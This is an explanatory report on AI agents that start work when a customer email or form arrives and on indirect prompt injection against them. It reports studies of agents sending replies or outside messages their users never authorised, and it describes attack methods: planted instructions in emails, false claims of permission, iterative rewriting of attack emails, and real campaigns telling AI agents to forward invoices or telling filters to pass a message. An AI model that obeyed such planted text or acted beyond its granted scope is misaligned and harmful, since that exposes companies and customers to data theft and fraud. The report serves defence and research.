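# AI agents set off by outside messages: from an incoming email or form to tool calls and lasting customer records

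## Business agents that start work when a message arrives

Companies have begun to connect AI agents to their inboxes, web forms and customer databases, so that an incoming message starts work without an employee asking for it. When a customer writes in about a broken appliance, for example, the agent finds her account, opens a file on the complaint and replies within minutes. This saves staff a lot of reading and typing, but it also lets strangers supply text that can steer the agent. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction.

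### The customer database

The database in this arrangement is usually a customer relationship management (CRM) system, where a company keeps its leads, contacts, accounts, support cases and tasks. Leads are potential buyers, while contacts and accounts are the people and organisations the company already deals with. Microsoft's *Effortlessly create and update cases with Case Management Agent* defines a case as a digital record with all the details of a support request. A task is an item on an employee's to-do list. Salesforce, a big CRM vendor, also mentions entitlements (the support a customer has a right to) and a log of emails and events for each lead or account in its guide to agent design.

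Salespeople and service representatives work from these records, often without having seen the conversation behind them. A representative who takes over a case depends on what a person or software entered earlier. Microsoft markets its case automation as giving the next person who helps the customer the full story in one place. But a wrong entry misleads people who had no part in making it.

### Agents, tool calls and runs

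A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a goal and a list of software actions, each with a short description, and lets it choose actions over several steps. When the model picks an action and fills in the inputs, other software carries the action out and returns the result. Each of these actions, such as reading a record or sending an email, is a tool call. A run is everything the agent does from when it starts until it stops. The tool calls in a run form an action chain, because each result shapes the next choice.

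Salesforce's guide to connecting agents with other systems describes a refund handled in four calls. The agent first fetches the order and checks that its status allows a refund. It then calls a routine that applies the company's rules, such as the return window and the customer's refund history. If the customer qualifies, the agent asks the payment provider to return the money. It marks the case as resolved and creates a follow-up task for the account's owner only after it has a transaction number. If the payment step fails, the agent stops and the case stays open. The model judges after each result whether the next step can go ahead, whereas in older automation a programmer would have fixed the sequence of steps in advance. The refund rules themselves are still ordinary software.

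In that example, a customer has asked for the refund in a conversation. Agents on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, often needed a prompt like this, typed into a chat window. In April 2025, Salesforce (2025) explained how developers could now start any active Agentforce agent from program code or from a "flow", its no-code automation tool. The integration guide includes a case with no human request. When a shopper abandons an expensive cart, a flow passes the customer's number, the cart's value and the products to a new agent session. The agent looks up the purchase history, picks a discount, sends the offer and logs a follow-up task. There is no conversation and nobody is waiting for an answer. Salesforce calls the event data "the complete input".

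### The event trigger in Copilot Studio

An event trigger is a rule that starts an agent when something happens, without a person prompting it. Microsoft offers these triggers in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents, and explains how they work in *Event trigger overview*.

The process begins with an event, which the agent's builder (Microsoft calls this person the maker) picks from a library. The event can be a new file in OneDrive, a completed task in Planner, a new or changed row in Dataverse (Microsoft's business database), or the passing of a set amount of time. The maker can narrow the event, for instance to changes in one table.

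When the event occurs, the trigger sends the agent a message called the trigger payload. The payload is plain text or JSON, a standard format for structured data, and contains details of the event and often instructions. For example, the default payload for a changed database row is "Use content from Body", so the agent receives the row's content and an instruction to use it. Makers can add their own instructions. Microsoft recommends this for agents with several triggers, because each payload can then hold the instructions for its own kind of event.

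Next the agent chooses what to do, based on the payload and on standing instructions that the maker wrote in advance to cover every event. In Microsoft's example, an agent watches for duplicate customer accounts. The payload contains the instruction to look for duplicate names in the table where a new row has appeared, and the standing instructions are to create a task for any duplicate it finds, with the details included. The agent can choose only from actions the maker has defined, and it uses their descriptions to do so.

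In the last step, execution, the agent runs the chosen actions. Microsoft advises makers to keep sequences below 15 consecutive actions, because complex agents can be unreliable on longer ones. For the agent to work unattended, every trigger and action that needs a login must use maker credentials, which are the access rights of the person who built the agent.

Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes how a maker can test an agent's response to an event before publishing the agent. The maker causes the event once, selects the resulting payload by hand, and watches the agent's response on an activity map. Once the agent is published, it reacts every time the event occurs, without the manual step.

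Microsoft writes in the overview that an agent receiving a payload carries out the directions in its standing instructions "and instructions sent through the trigger payload". Microsoft plainly means instructions added by the maker, but the payload also carries the details of the event. If the event is an incoming email, those details can include a stranger's words, which then reach the model in the same message as the maker's directions. Elsewhere on the page, Microsoft states that agents act only on their maker's design and instructions. This is a fair description of the available actions, which the maker controls, but a less accurate one of how the agent chooses among them, since that depends partly on what the message contains.

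### Products on sale

Companies can build their own agents with Copilot Studio. Microsoft also sells a finished one, the Case Management Agent, as part of Dynamics 365 Customer Service. Its public preview began in April 2025, and Microsoft (2025) gave 31 October 2025 as the date of general availability. Microsoft says the agent can create, update, resolve, follow up on and close cases, and customers can switch on each of these functions separately.

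A set of rules called automatic record creation turns an incoming email into a case, and the agent fills in the fields an administrator has chosen. In an example from Microsoft, the agent fills in the product, priority and serial number whenever the case's category is "product defect". An optional setting lets the agent overwrite fields that a human representative has already edited. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described an additional classifier that checks each email and filters out irrelevant ones before a case is created.

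The newest feature tries to resolve a customer's email before opening a case. On 1 September 2026, in a notice to administrators, Microsoft's *Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026) announced that the feature would be generally available on 30 September. The system works out what the customer wants, checks whether it has the information and actions it needs, and answers. By default, it opens a case only if the customer is dissatisfied or the problem remains, and then gives a representative the conversation and a list of the actions taken.

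Salesforce's closest equivalent is Agentforce for Service on email. In a product session on its Summer '25 release, Salesforce presented email agents that "autonomously respond to customer email inquiries", with parcel tracking as the example. An administrator links the agent to the addresses that feed the company's case system and can make the agent the owner of the resulting cases. A member of Salesforce's community forum explained in October 2025 that the customer's email becomes a case, and the agent either replies, with a note that an AI agent sent the message, or passes the case to a person. Customers can also create cases themselves through web support, which Salesforce teaches new administrators to set up.

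Companies also sell such agents for marketing, sales and customer service. Salesforce's *Release in a Box*, a summary of the Spring '26 release, describes Two-Way Email, in which an agent detects a reply to a marketing message and responds at once. Oracle's *Configure automatic response to new inbound email requests* describes an agent that answers a new email with suggestions from public help articles and opens a service request if the customer still needs help.

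### From draft to full automation

How much of this happens without a person depends on a setting. In its guide to case resolution, Microsoft offers four levels of automation, which an administrator sets separately for each line of business:

- **Disabled.** The agent drafts no replies.
- **Shadow mode**, still a preview feature. The agent predicts what it would do on live cases, and staff can inspect the predictions, but it sends no email and changes no record.
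- **Require agent confirmation.** The software drafts each reply, and a representative reviews and sends it. ("Agent" here has its older call-centre meaning, a human being.)
- **Full.** The software resolves cases and sends the replies itself.

For full automation, the company must create an application user (an account in the software's own name), give it the role of a customer service representative, and connect it to a shared mailbox for outgoing mail. At the confirmation level, a human sends the mail, so the company needs neither the account nor the mailbox.

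The confirmation level governs the email but not the customer record. In Microsoft's comparison of the two modes, the agent updates case fields from the customer's answers in both, provided the company has configured updates. A representative may therefore be reviewing a draft reply to a case whose fields the agent has already changed. In one entry for the supervised mode, the agent drafts a solution and then sends the email. This contradicts the definition of the level and is an error, or at least an ambiguity, so a company that relies on the distinction between the modes should test it.

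Salesforce's closest match to the confirmation level is Review Before Send, a sales feature added in the Spring '26 release. With it, sellers approve or edit an agent's messages before they go out.

### A faulty kettle

Suppose a customer emails a retailer to report that the kettle she bought in March has started to leak. She gives the serial number and asks what to do. The email sets off the trigger, and the agent receives her message in the payload and makes the following calls.

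| Step | Tool call | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer's contact and account | Reads |
| 2 | Check the purchase date and warranty | Reads |
| 3 | Open a case with the product, serial number and fault | Writes to the CRM |
| 4 | Create a task for the returns team | Writes to the CRM |
| 5 | Draft a reply with return instructions | Writes a draft |
| 6 | Send the reply | Leaves the company |

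The steps form a chain because later ones depend on the results of earlier ones. The agent needs the account from the first step to attach the case to the right customer, and the result of the warranty check determines what the reply offers her. If the warranty had expired, the agent might skip the task for the returns team and draft a repair quote.

With a confirmation setting, the run ends at step 5 and a representative decides whether to send, while with full automation the agent also takes step 6. Steps 3 and 4 take effect in either case, so the returns team will find the task on its list even if no one has read the email yet. From the retailer's point of view, step 2 only reads data, but if the manufacturer holds the warranty records, the lookup sends the serial number, and perhaps the customer's name, to another firm.

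In an article on autonomous case resolution, Microsoft gives the example of a customer who emails about a defective product. Without human involvement, the agent identifies the problem, asks a second, specialised agent to check the warranty, and sends a replacement confirmation. Unlike a draft, the sent confirmation commits the company to replacing the product.

### Why companies want them

Much customer email is repetitive, and it arrives at all hours. Salesforce's *Why Your Customer Service Emails Aren’t Working* describes overloaded representatives who send quick, generic replies, and presents Agentforce as the remedy. In an October 2025 implementation guide, Salesforce (2025) uses the example of a fictional medical device maker whose support team spends its time on routine questions while customers wait. The device maker hopes to cut the time spent on each case by 25%. It plans to expand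 the agent's role cautiously. The first version looks up, summarises and creates cases, the second can also add comments, and only the third may change a case's status.

Speed matters even more in sales, where a slow answer can lose a buyer. Salesforce, describing its own product, says that an email sales agent first responds in under five minutes, compared with 8 to 24 hours otherwise, and claims that a sales team can cover two to five times as many leads. The faster response is easy to believe, since software can answer at night, but a fast reply is not necessarily a good one, and Salesforce concedes that the agent may miss subtle signals from a prospect.

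Vendors are investing as if demand were strong. In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Fin's agent answers customers by email, chat and phone. Salesforce's Winter '27 release followed four months later. In *Top Innovations in the Winter ’27 Release*, Salesforce claims that agents "now run entire workflows", including resolving service cases.

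Salesforce reported that its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in its third fiscal quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated basis, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The total includes every AI feature the company sells, even those that an employee starts by hand, so runs that began with a customer's email could be a large or very small share of it.

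## When text in a message is taken as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, an agent follows planted text as if it were an instruction. The attack is "indirect" because attackers don't need access to the agent. They send an email or fill in a web form, and the company's software passes their text to the model.

Researchers who count such attacks need a stricter test. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, count an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the attacker achieved their goal. An attack aimed at a payment has failed if the agent only mentions the planted text in a summary. If an agent emails a customer's file to the wrong person because it misread an address, the error is a problem for the company but doesn't count as an attack.

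### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the software around the model assembles this sequence from the builder's standing instructions, the user's request if there is one, the agent's earlier actions, and whatever its tools have returned. Zhao and colleagues write the input at step t as x = Γ(C), where C is the collection of these parts and Γ is the routine that turns them into one sequence. The model chooses its next action based on x. A customer's email belongs to the untrusted part of C, but in x it is text like the other parts.

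The software usually labels the parts, such as "user" or "tool result", and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. This training helps a good deal, but it only makes a model likely to follow the labels. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Google DeepMind said that models "sometimes struggle to differentiate" between a user's real instructions and manipulative commands in the data they retrieve. Event triggers in Copilot Studio make this harder because the maker's directions and a stranger's words can arrive in the same payload.

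SQL injection is a similar attack on databases. The attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname, and poorly written software pastes them into a query. The standard remedy is to send the query and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls prompt injection "roughly analogous" to SQL injection, but says that prompt injection has no complete technical solution. A language model has no separate channel for text that it must read but not interpret. Even if it had one, a company could hardly use it, because the company wants the agent to interpret what customers write.

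### Related attacks and ordinary mistakes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines three kinds of attack. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions from the system or its developer. In an indirect prompt injection, malicious instructions in third-party content are meant to redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training so that it gives harmful help. A customer who gets a chat agent to ignore its developer's rules on discounts has used direct injection, while someone who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it.

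Direct and indirect injection are harder to tell apart with event-triggered agents, because the sender of the email may be the only person the agent hears from. The sender still isn't a user in OpenAI's sense, since the company running the agent has not given strangers authority over it, so an emailed injection counts as indirect. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, instead calls an injection direct if it is meant to make an agent act, and indirect if it is meant to make a security filter pass a bad message.

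Phishing deceives people, whereas prompt injections "manipulate machine reasoning rather than human behavior", as Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*. A single email can attempt both. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a fraud campaign of more than a million emails, in which someone posed as the chief executives of various companies and asked their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails showed signs that AI had helped to write them, but this was not prompt injection because they were aimed at human readers.

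ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, has a category called *Triggered*. It covers injections set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment, and MITRE notes that they often target agents. A malicious email that starts a case agent is therefore both indirect, because of where the text comes from, and triggered, because of how it takes effect. An employee can also set off an injection by asking for a summary of her inbox. The category includes injections that have been in the company's systems for some time, such as in a customer record.

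### Requests an agent should act on

Suppose a customer emails a company to say that she has moved and asks it to send her order to the new address. The agent should change the address. The company authorized this when it decided that customers may change their own delivery addresses, and the email is only a request to do so. If she also asked for the names of other customers in her street, the agent should refuse that request, because the company has given nobody the right to that information.

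An impostor could send the same email. The agent would then follow the company's procedure correctly but rely on a false identity, as a human clerk might. This looks more like ordinary impersonation than prompt injection, and the company needs a way to check who is writing more than it needs a better model. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, define prompt injection more broadly and count a false claim about who is asking, or on what authority, as one of its main forms.

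A supplier who writes "please confirm today" may be honest, but whether the agent should reply depends on what the company has asked it to do. If the agent's job is to acknowledge deliveries, it should send the confirmation. If an employee asked only for a summary of her email, it should tell her that the supplier is waiting for an answer.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested cases like this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in one clause. The neutral version contains an ordinary request, sometimes with a remark that an automatic reply would be fine. In the other, the sender politely claims authority that the user never gave, for instance by saying that the recipient's assistant already has permission to reply. They combined each email with two user requests, one that allowed the assistant to send replies and one that allowed it only to read.

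The first test used Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers from Meta that look for injections. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions of the emails apart. The low scores are understandable, since Meta trained the classifiers to spot cruder attacks, and nobody can tell whether a claim of permission is false without knowing what the user permitted. Still, the scores mean that a company cannot rely on such a filter to catch a politely worded lie.

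The researchers then tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, as the email assistant. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, it replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim made little difference, and the model failed mainly by ignoring the limits of the user's request. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have covered only crude injection patterns, or assumed a simpler setting in which outside text should never lead to action.

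SecAlign also missed more injections than Llama when the researchers asked both models to summarise emails and report suspicious content. Neither model sent any email when tested on about 4,300 injections written by people, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

Security companies often advise their customers to treat messages as data and never as instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports this advice from Barracuda, an email security company, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. It is good advice if it means that the agent should take a message as evidence of what the sender wants and then apply the company's rules. If the agent ignored every request, a customer who wrote to change her delivery address would never get her order there. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has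 approved it. An agent that disregards all such statements will also disregard a real approval.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

From examples like this one, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build a general argument, published in May 2026, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its context, which specify the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from information to an agent's actions. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

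1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, including who is asking and on what authority.
2. When the agent has to decide, it knows some of this context only from claims that it cannot check.
3. An attacker can make the same claims falsely. An attacker can also leave the facts alone and appeal to the user's interests, for example by saying that an important client is about to leave.
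4. If the agent has exactly the same information in a genuine case and in an attack, it must act with the same probability in both.
5. It will therefore carry out some attacks, refuse some legitimate requests, or both.

Suppose an attack and a genuine message look the same to the agent, and let p be the probability that it acts on either one. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine message with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. An agent that acts on 90% of such messages will carry out 90% of the attacks and refuse 10% of the genuine messages. An agent with a fixed rule either always acts or always refuses, so it gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

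The proof is sound, but as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say, it applies only where a genuine case and an attack look identical to the agent. It doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair. Extra checks can remove the ambiguity. For example, if the company sends a code to the phone number on file before it changes an address, the agent can tell an honest customer from an impostor who doesn't have her phone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some of the stories an attacker can tell, and that ambiguous cases will become more common as agents work more independently. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on how companies will use agents, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

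The theorem also doesn't account for how often each case occurs or how much harm each error does. A retailer can have its agent refuse every emailed request to change a supplier's bank details and pass the request to an employee, which adds some delay. For that action p is zero and the attack fails. The argument isn't specific to language models, because a human clerk with the same information would face the same choice. It gives a reason to expect that better models alone won't end the problem, but it doesn't rule out companies keeping the damage small.

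Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 of their scenarios and had an AI model rewrite the emails after each failure, in up to three separate series of 15 attempts. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the user had not authorised to send anything. The original emails worked in one in 150 cases (0.67%), and rewriting raised this to 96.7%. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The successful attacks all supplied false evidence of the user's consent, which the assistant had no means of checking.

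The test conditions were unfavorable to the assistant, though. The attacking model could read the assistant's instructions, which a stranger normally can't do. Those instructions also told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without the most obvious check, asking the user first. Event-triggered agents often can't make that check either, because no user is there to ask.

In another test, the attacking model was supposed to use only persuasion, without inventing any agreement. The attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the figure with caution because the attacking model did not always follow the rules.

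Two further experiments involved no attacker. In one, a user put an agent in charge of a certain kind of request, and a colleague later asked for something outside it. Without a history of earlier requests, three leading models carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of these out-of-scope requests. With some history, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

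In the other experiment, a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the agent was allowed to do and a message to an outside contact that it was not allowed to send. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed her approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2 fell to 12%. These are ordinary mistakes by the definition above, since nobody planted anything. The results suggest that companies could reduce such mistakes simply by writing down what the agent may not do as well as what it may.

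### How often attacks succeed

Zhao and colleagues built LivePI to measure indirect prompt injection under realistic conditions. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a real server and gave it working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small sum. The benchmark covers seven channels: three group-chat services, email, local documents, links to code repositories, and tutorial pages on the web. The attacks had five goals, such as sending a summary of private emails to a stranger, switching off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency. Some techniques don't suit every channel, so the benchmark has 169 cases rather than every possible combination. An AI judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers also checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a completed transaction.

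| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository links | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorials | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

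For email, 2% means that one attack in 50 worked, and 20% means that ten in 50 did. The totals are not very informative by themselves because they depend on how many cases each channel contributed. The repository figures are based on only four cases.

Every model obeyed strangers in the group chat, even the one that had resisted 49 of the 50 emails, because OpenClaw passed group messages to the model with the label "user", while emails arrived as tool results. The label therefore matters a great deal, and the developer of the surrounding software chooses it. If a platform's event trigger passes an incoming email to the model as a user's message, the results may be closer to the group-chat row than to the email row. LivePI did not test that arrangement.

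Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence with two layers. A filter checks for suspicious patterns before the model reads anything, and a set of fixed rules then allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. On a separate set of harmless tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. But the researchers wrote seven of the rules to protect the kinds of resources their own attacks targeted, and they tested the defence on only one model. They say it shouldn't count as general protection. Still, the results are encouraging for such simple rules on tool calls.

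Newer models resist injection much better. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also withstood 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI generated the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trained Astra with a method built on the same system, so other kinds of attack might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that percentages like these describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach at a real company.

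Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are similar. According to The Decoder, none of the attacks on the model's browser agent worked in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, and it included prompt injection in its tests of Mythos 5.1.

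There is less evidence on Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security company, says its benchmark of office tasks, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known test in which any attack has worked on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is very resistant but not immune. In its own tests, described in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google uses automated attackers to refine a malicious email until it works as well as possible, then measures how often the agent discloses sensitive information. Google argues that weak attacks would reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

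### Low rates and repeated attempts

An attacker can write to a public support address as often as he likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.5% and 200 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, the chance would be about 34%.

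Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. In practice this is rarely true. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Some situations seem to have resisted however often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

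Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts, as the rewriting experiment showed. Outcomes also tend to be similar across companies whose agents run on the same model with similar instructions, so the same email sent to 200 such companies will tend to fail at nearly all of them or work at many.

The calculation counts only attacks, so ordinary messages don't add to the risk. A retailer that receives 10,000 emails a day about kettles is at risk from a 0.5% success rate only if some of the senders are attackers, and the rate doesn't measure how many are.

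### Attempts in real mail

Most of the injections that security companies have found in real email were aimed at spam and phishing filters. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing tried to make AI security tools judge a message harmless. SC Media reported a malicious email containing text that told an AI scanner the message was a routine, low-risk invoice notice. According to Sublime Security, whether this works depends on the rest of the message, because a filter also weighs signs such as suspicious links and an unknown sender. If it works, a person receives a dangerous email, but no agent has acted on the attacker's behalf.

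The attacker's purpose is sometimes unclear. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* describes a phishing campaign containing what looked like an injection. The researcher who found it says it could also have been meaningless filler or a false trail.

In October 2026, security companies also described emails aimed at assistants and agents. Mascellino reports that Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign with a lure for the human reader and separate text meant to make the reader's AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with text telling an AI assistant to include in its summary a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker.

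Sublime Security observed the clearest case on 22 October and reported it four days later in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives the details. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the recipients' companies, added invented earlier correspondence, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. This was conventional fraud aimed at people, but the emails also instructed any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its invoice to an address at the company's own accounts department.

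The instruction was only to forward an invoice, which many companies would let an agent do. Forwarding it would not have moved any money, but an employee in accounts might have trusted the invoice more because it came from a colleague's mailbox. Trent points out that the forwarded message could also have set off automated invoice intake. When Sublime tried the email on several AI models, some never mentioned the planted instruction, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised it and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not mention any agent that forwarded the email outside these tests, or any company that paid.

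Most of the evidence from real mail also shows that people are attempting attacks, but seldom that they have succeeded. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has no obvious reason to play them down. The true number may be higher, because a company might never notice that its agent had forwarded an email it shouldn't have.

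## How one message leads to a series of tool calls

The invoice fraudsters whom Sublime Security observed in October 2026 only wanted AI agents to forward an email. An agent connected to customer records can take a series of actions, choosing each one based on what it has already read. If it mistakes part of an email for an instruction, the error can affect everything it does afterwards.

### The agent loop

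An agent works in a loop. The model plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again, until it judges that the job is finished.

In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, C is the collection of everything that goes into the model's input. If the model takes action a(t) at step t and the tool returns result r(t), the collection for the next step is

C(t+1) = C(t) ∪ {a(t), r(t)}.

In this simple version the collection only grows, so an email the agent read at the first step is still part of its input at the fifth. The company usually wants this, because an agent handling the leaking kettle needs the serial number when it checks the warranty and again when it opens the case. But if the agent has taken a sentence in the email as an instruction, that sentence also stays in the input at every later step.

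The agent's own actions also go into the collection. Suppose a planted sentence leads it to look up a confidential file. The next time it plans, its input contains the sentence, its own decision to fetch the file, and the file's contents. Sending the file to someone may now look like the natural way to finish the job. The model has a new chance to detect the problem each time it plans, and sometimes it will, but the misleading material is still in its input.

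Microsoft calls the planning part of Copilot Studio the generative orchestrator. Microsoft says it can build a new plan of several steps for each incoming message or event, and can combine tools, knowledge sources (documents and databases the agent can search) and topics (conversation flows the maker laid out in advance).

### An email to the invoice mailbox

In January 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described how a single email could divert such a plan. The scenario is hypothetical, but they based it on attack techniques they had observed or saw emerging.

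Contoso, a fictional company in Microsoft's examples, has a finance agent that starts whenever an email reaches the company's invoice mailbox. The agent has one tool that creates or updates CRM records with the payment details from an invoice, and another that emails a confirmation to the sender. To answer questions about payment terms and refunds, it can also search a finance policy file the company uploaded. Its standing instructions tell it to handle only invoice data and basic finance questions.

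An attacker then sends an email that looks like an invoice but also contains instructions for the agent to search the company's knowledge for sensitive information unrelated to the invoice and send what it finds to the attacker's mailbox.

| Step | Intended chain | Diverted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email arrives and starts the agent | An email arrives and starts the agent |
| 2 | The agent reads the invoice details | The agent reads the invoice details and the planted instructions |
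| **3: the chains part** | It plans to record the invoice and confirm receipt | It adds a search for unrelated information to the plan |
| 4 | It writes the payment details to the CRM | It searches the company's knowledge |
| 5 | It emails a confirmation to the sender | It emails the search results to the attacker |

The chains diverge at step 3, where the agent misjudges what the email is for before any tool has run. The search call and the outgoing email both follow from the same faulty plan.

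Microsoft does not say whether the diverted agent also records the invoice, but nothing in the attack prevents it from doing so. If it did, the finance team would find the CRM entry it expected, with no sign that the run had included anything else.

The only knowledge source Microsoft lists in this scenario is the finance policy file, and a stranger would gain little from learning Contoso's payment terms. The attack becomes serious if the company has also given the agent material such as price agreements or a list of customer contacts. Companies have a reason to add such material because it lets the agent answer more questions.

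### Permitted calls in a harmful order

Contoso allows every call in the diverted chain. The agent may search company knowledge, and it may email people outside the company because it could not confirm invoices otherwise. If the attacker wrote from the mailbox that receives the results, the recipient is also the same as in the intended chain, and only the search query and the content of the email differ.

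Ordinary access controls check each call separately to establish whether this account may use this tool on this data, and each of these calls is allowed. The harm comes from combining them, when the agent reads information that outsiders can't reach and then puts it in a message to an outsider. Microsoft describes the result as behaviour "entirely within the agent's allowed permissions", which makes it hard to detect with traditional security tools. Microsoft's response is to have its Defender security software run a check before each call.

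A maker who approves a list of tools has in effect approved every order in which the agent could use them. With three tools, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences of four calls, before counting the different inputs each call could take. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless. In older automation, an email could not add a knowledge search to a program that had no such step. Companies buy agents partly because agents can put together steps that nobody planned for, so a vendor can't simply remove this freedom as it would a defect.

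Microsoft compares using an agent's capabilities to running code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can use only what it finds inside. Someone who controls the agent's plan can use all of the agent's capabilities, but nothing else. Contoso's agent has no tool for making payments, so no email can get it to pay an invoice. Its searches are limited by the access the company has given the agent, not by the sender's own access.

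In another scenario from the same article, an employee adds instructions to a shared file. An agent summarising the file then opens a second one, which the employee has no right to see, and tries to email its contents to an outside address. The agent encounters the instructions in a file it opens during the run, rather than in the message that started the run.

### Hijacked chains and ordinary errors

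A chain can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose Contoso has two suppliers with similar names, and the agent attaches an invoice to the wrong one. It then writes the payment details to the wrong record and sends a confirmation that quotes the wrong account number. Each call is permitted, and the first error causes the later ones, as in the diverted chain.

Such errors are more likely in longer chains. If an agent gets each action right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 15 actions without a mistake only about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). Real errors are not independent, since one wrong lookup can spoil several later steps. An agent may also notice a bad result and correct it. Still, the calculation helps explain why Microsoft advises makers to keep sequences below 15 actions.

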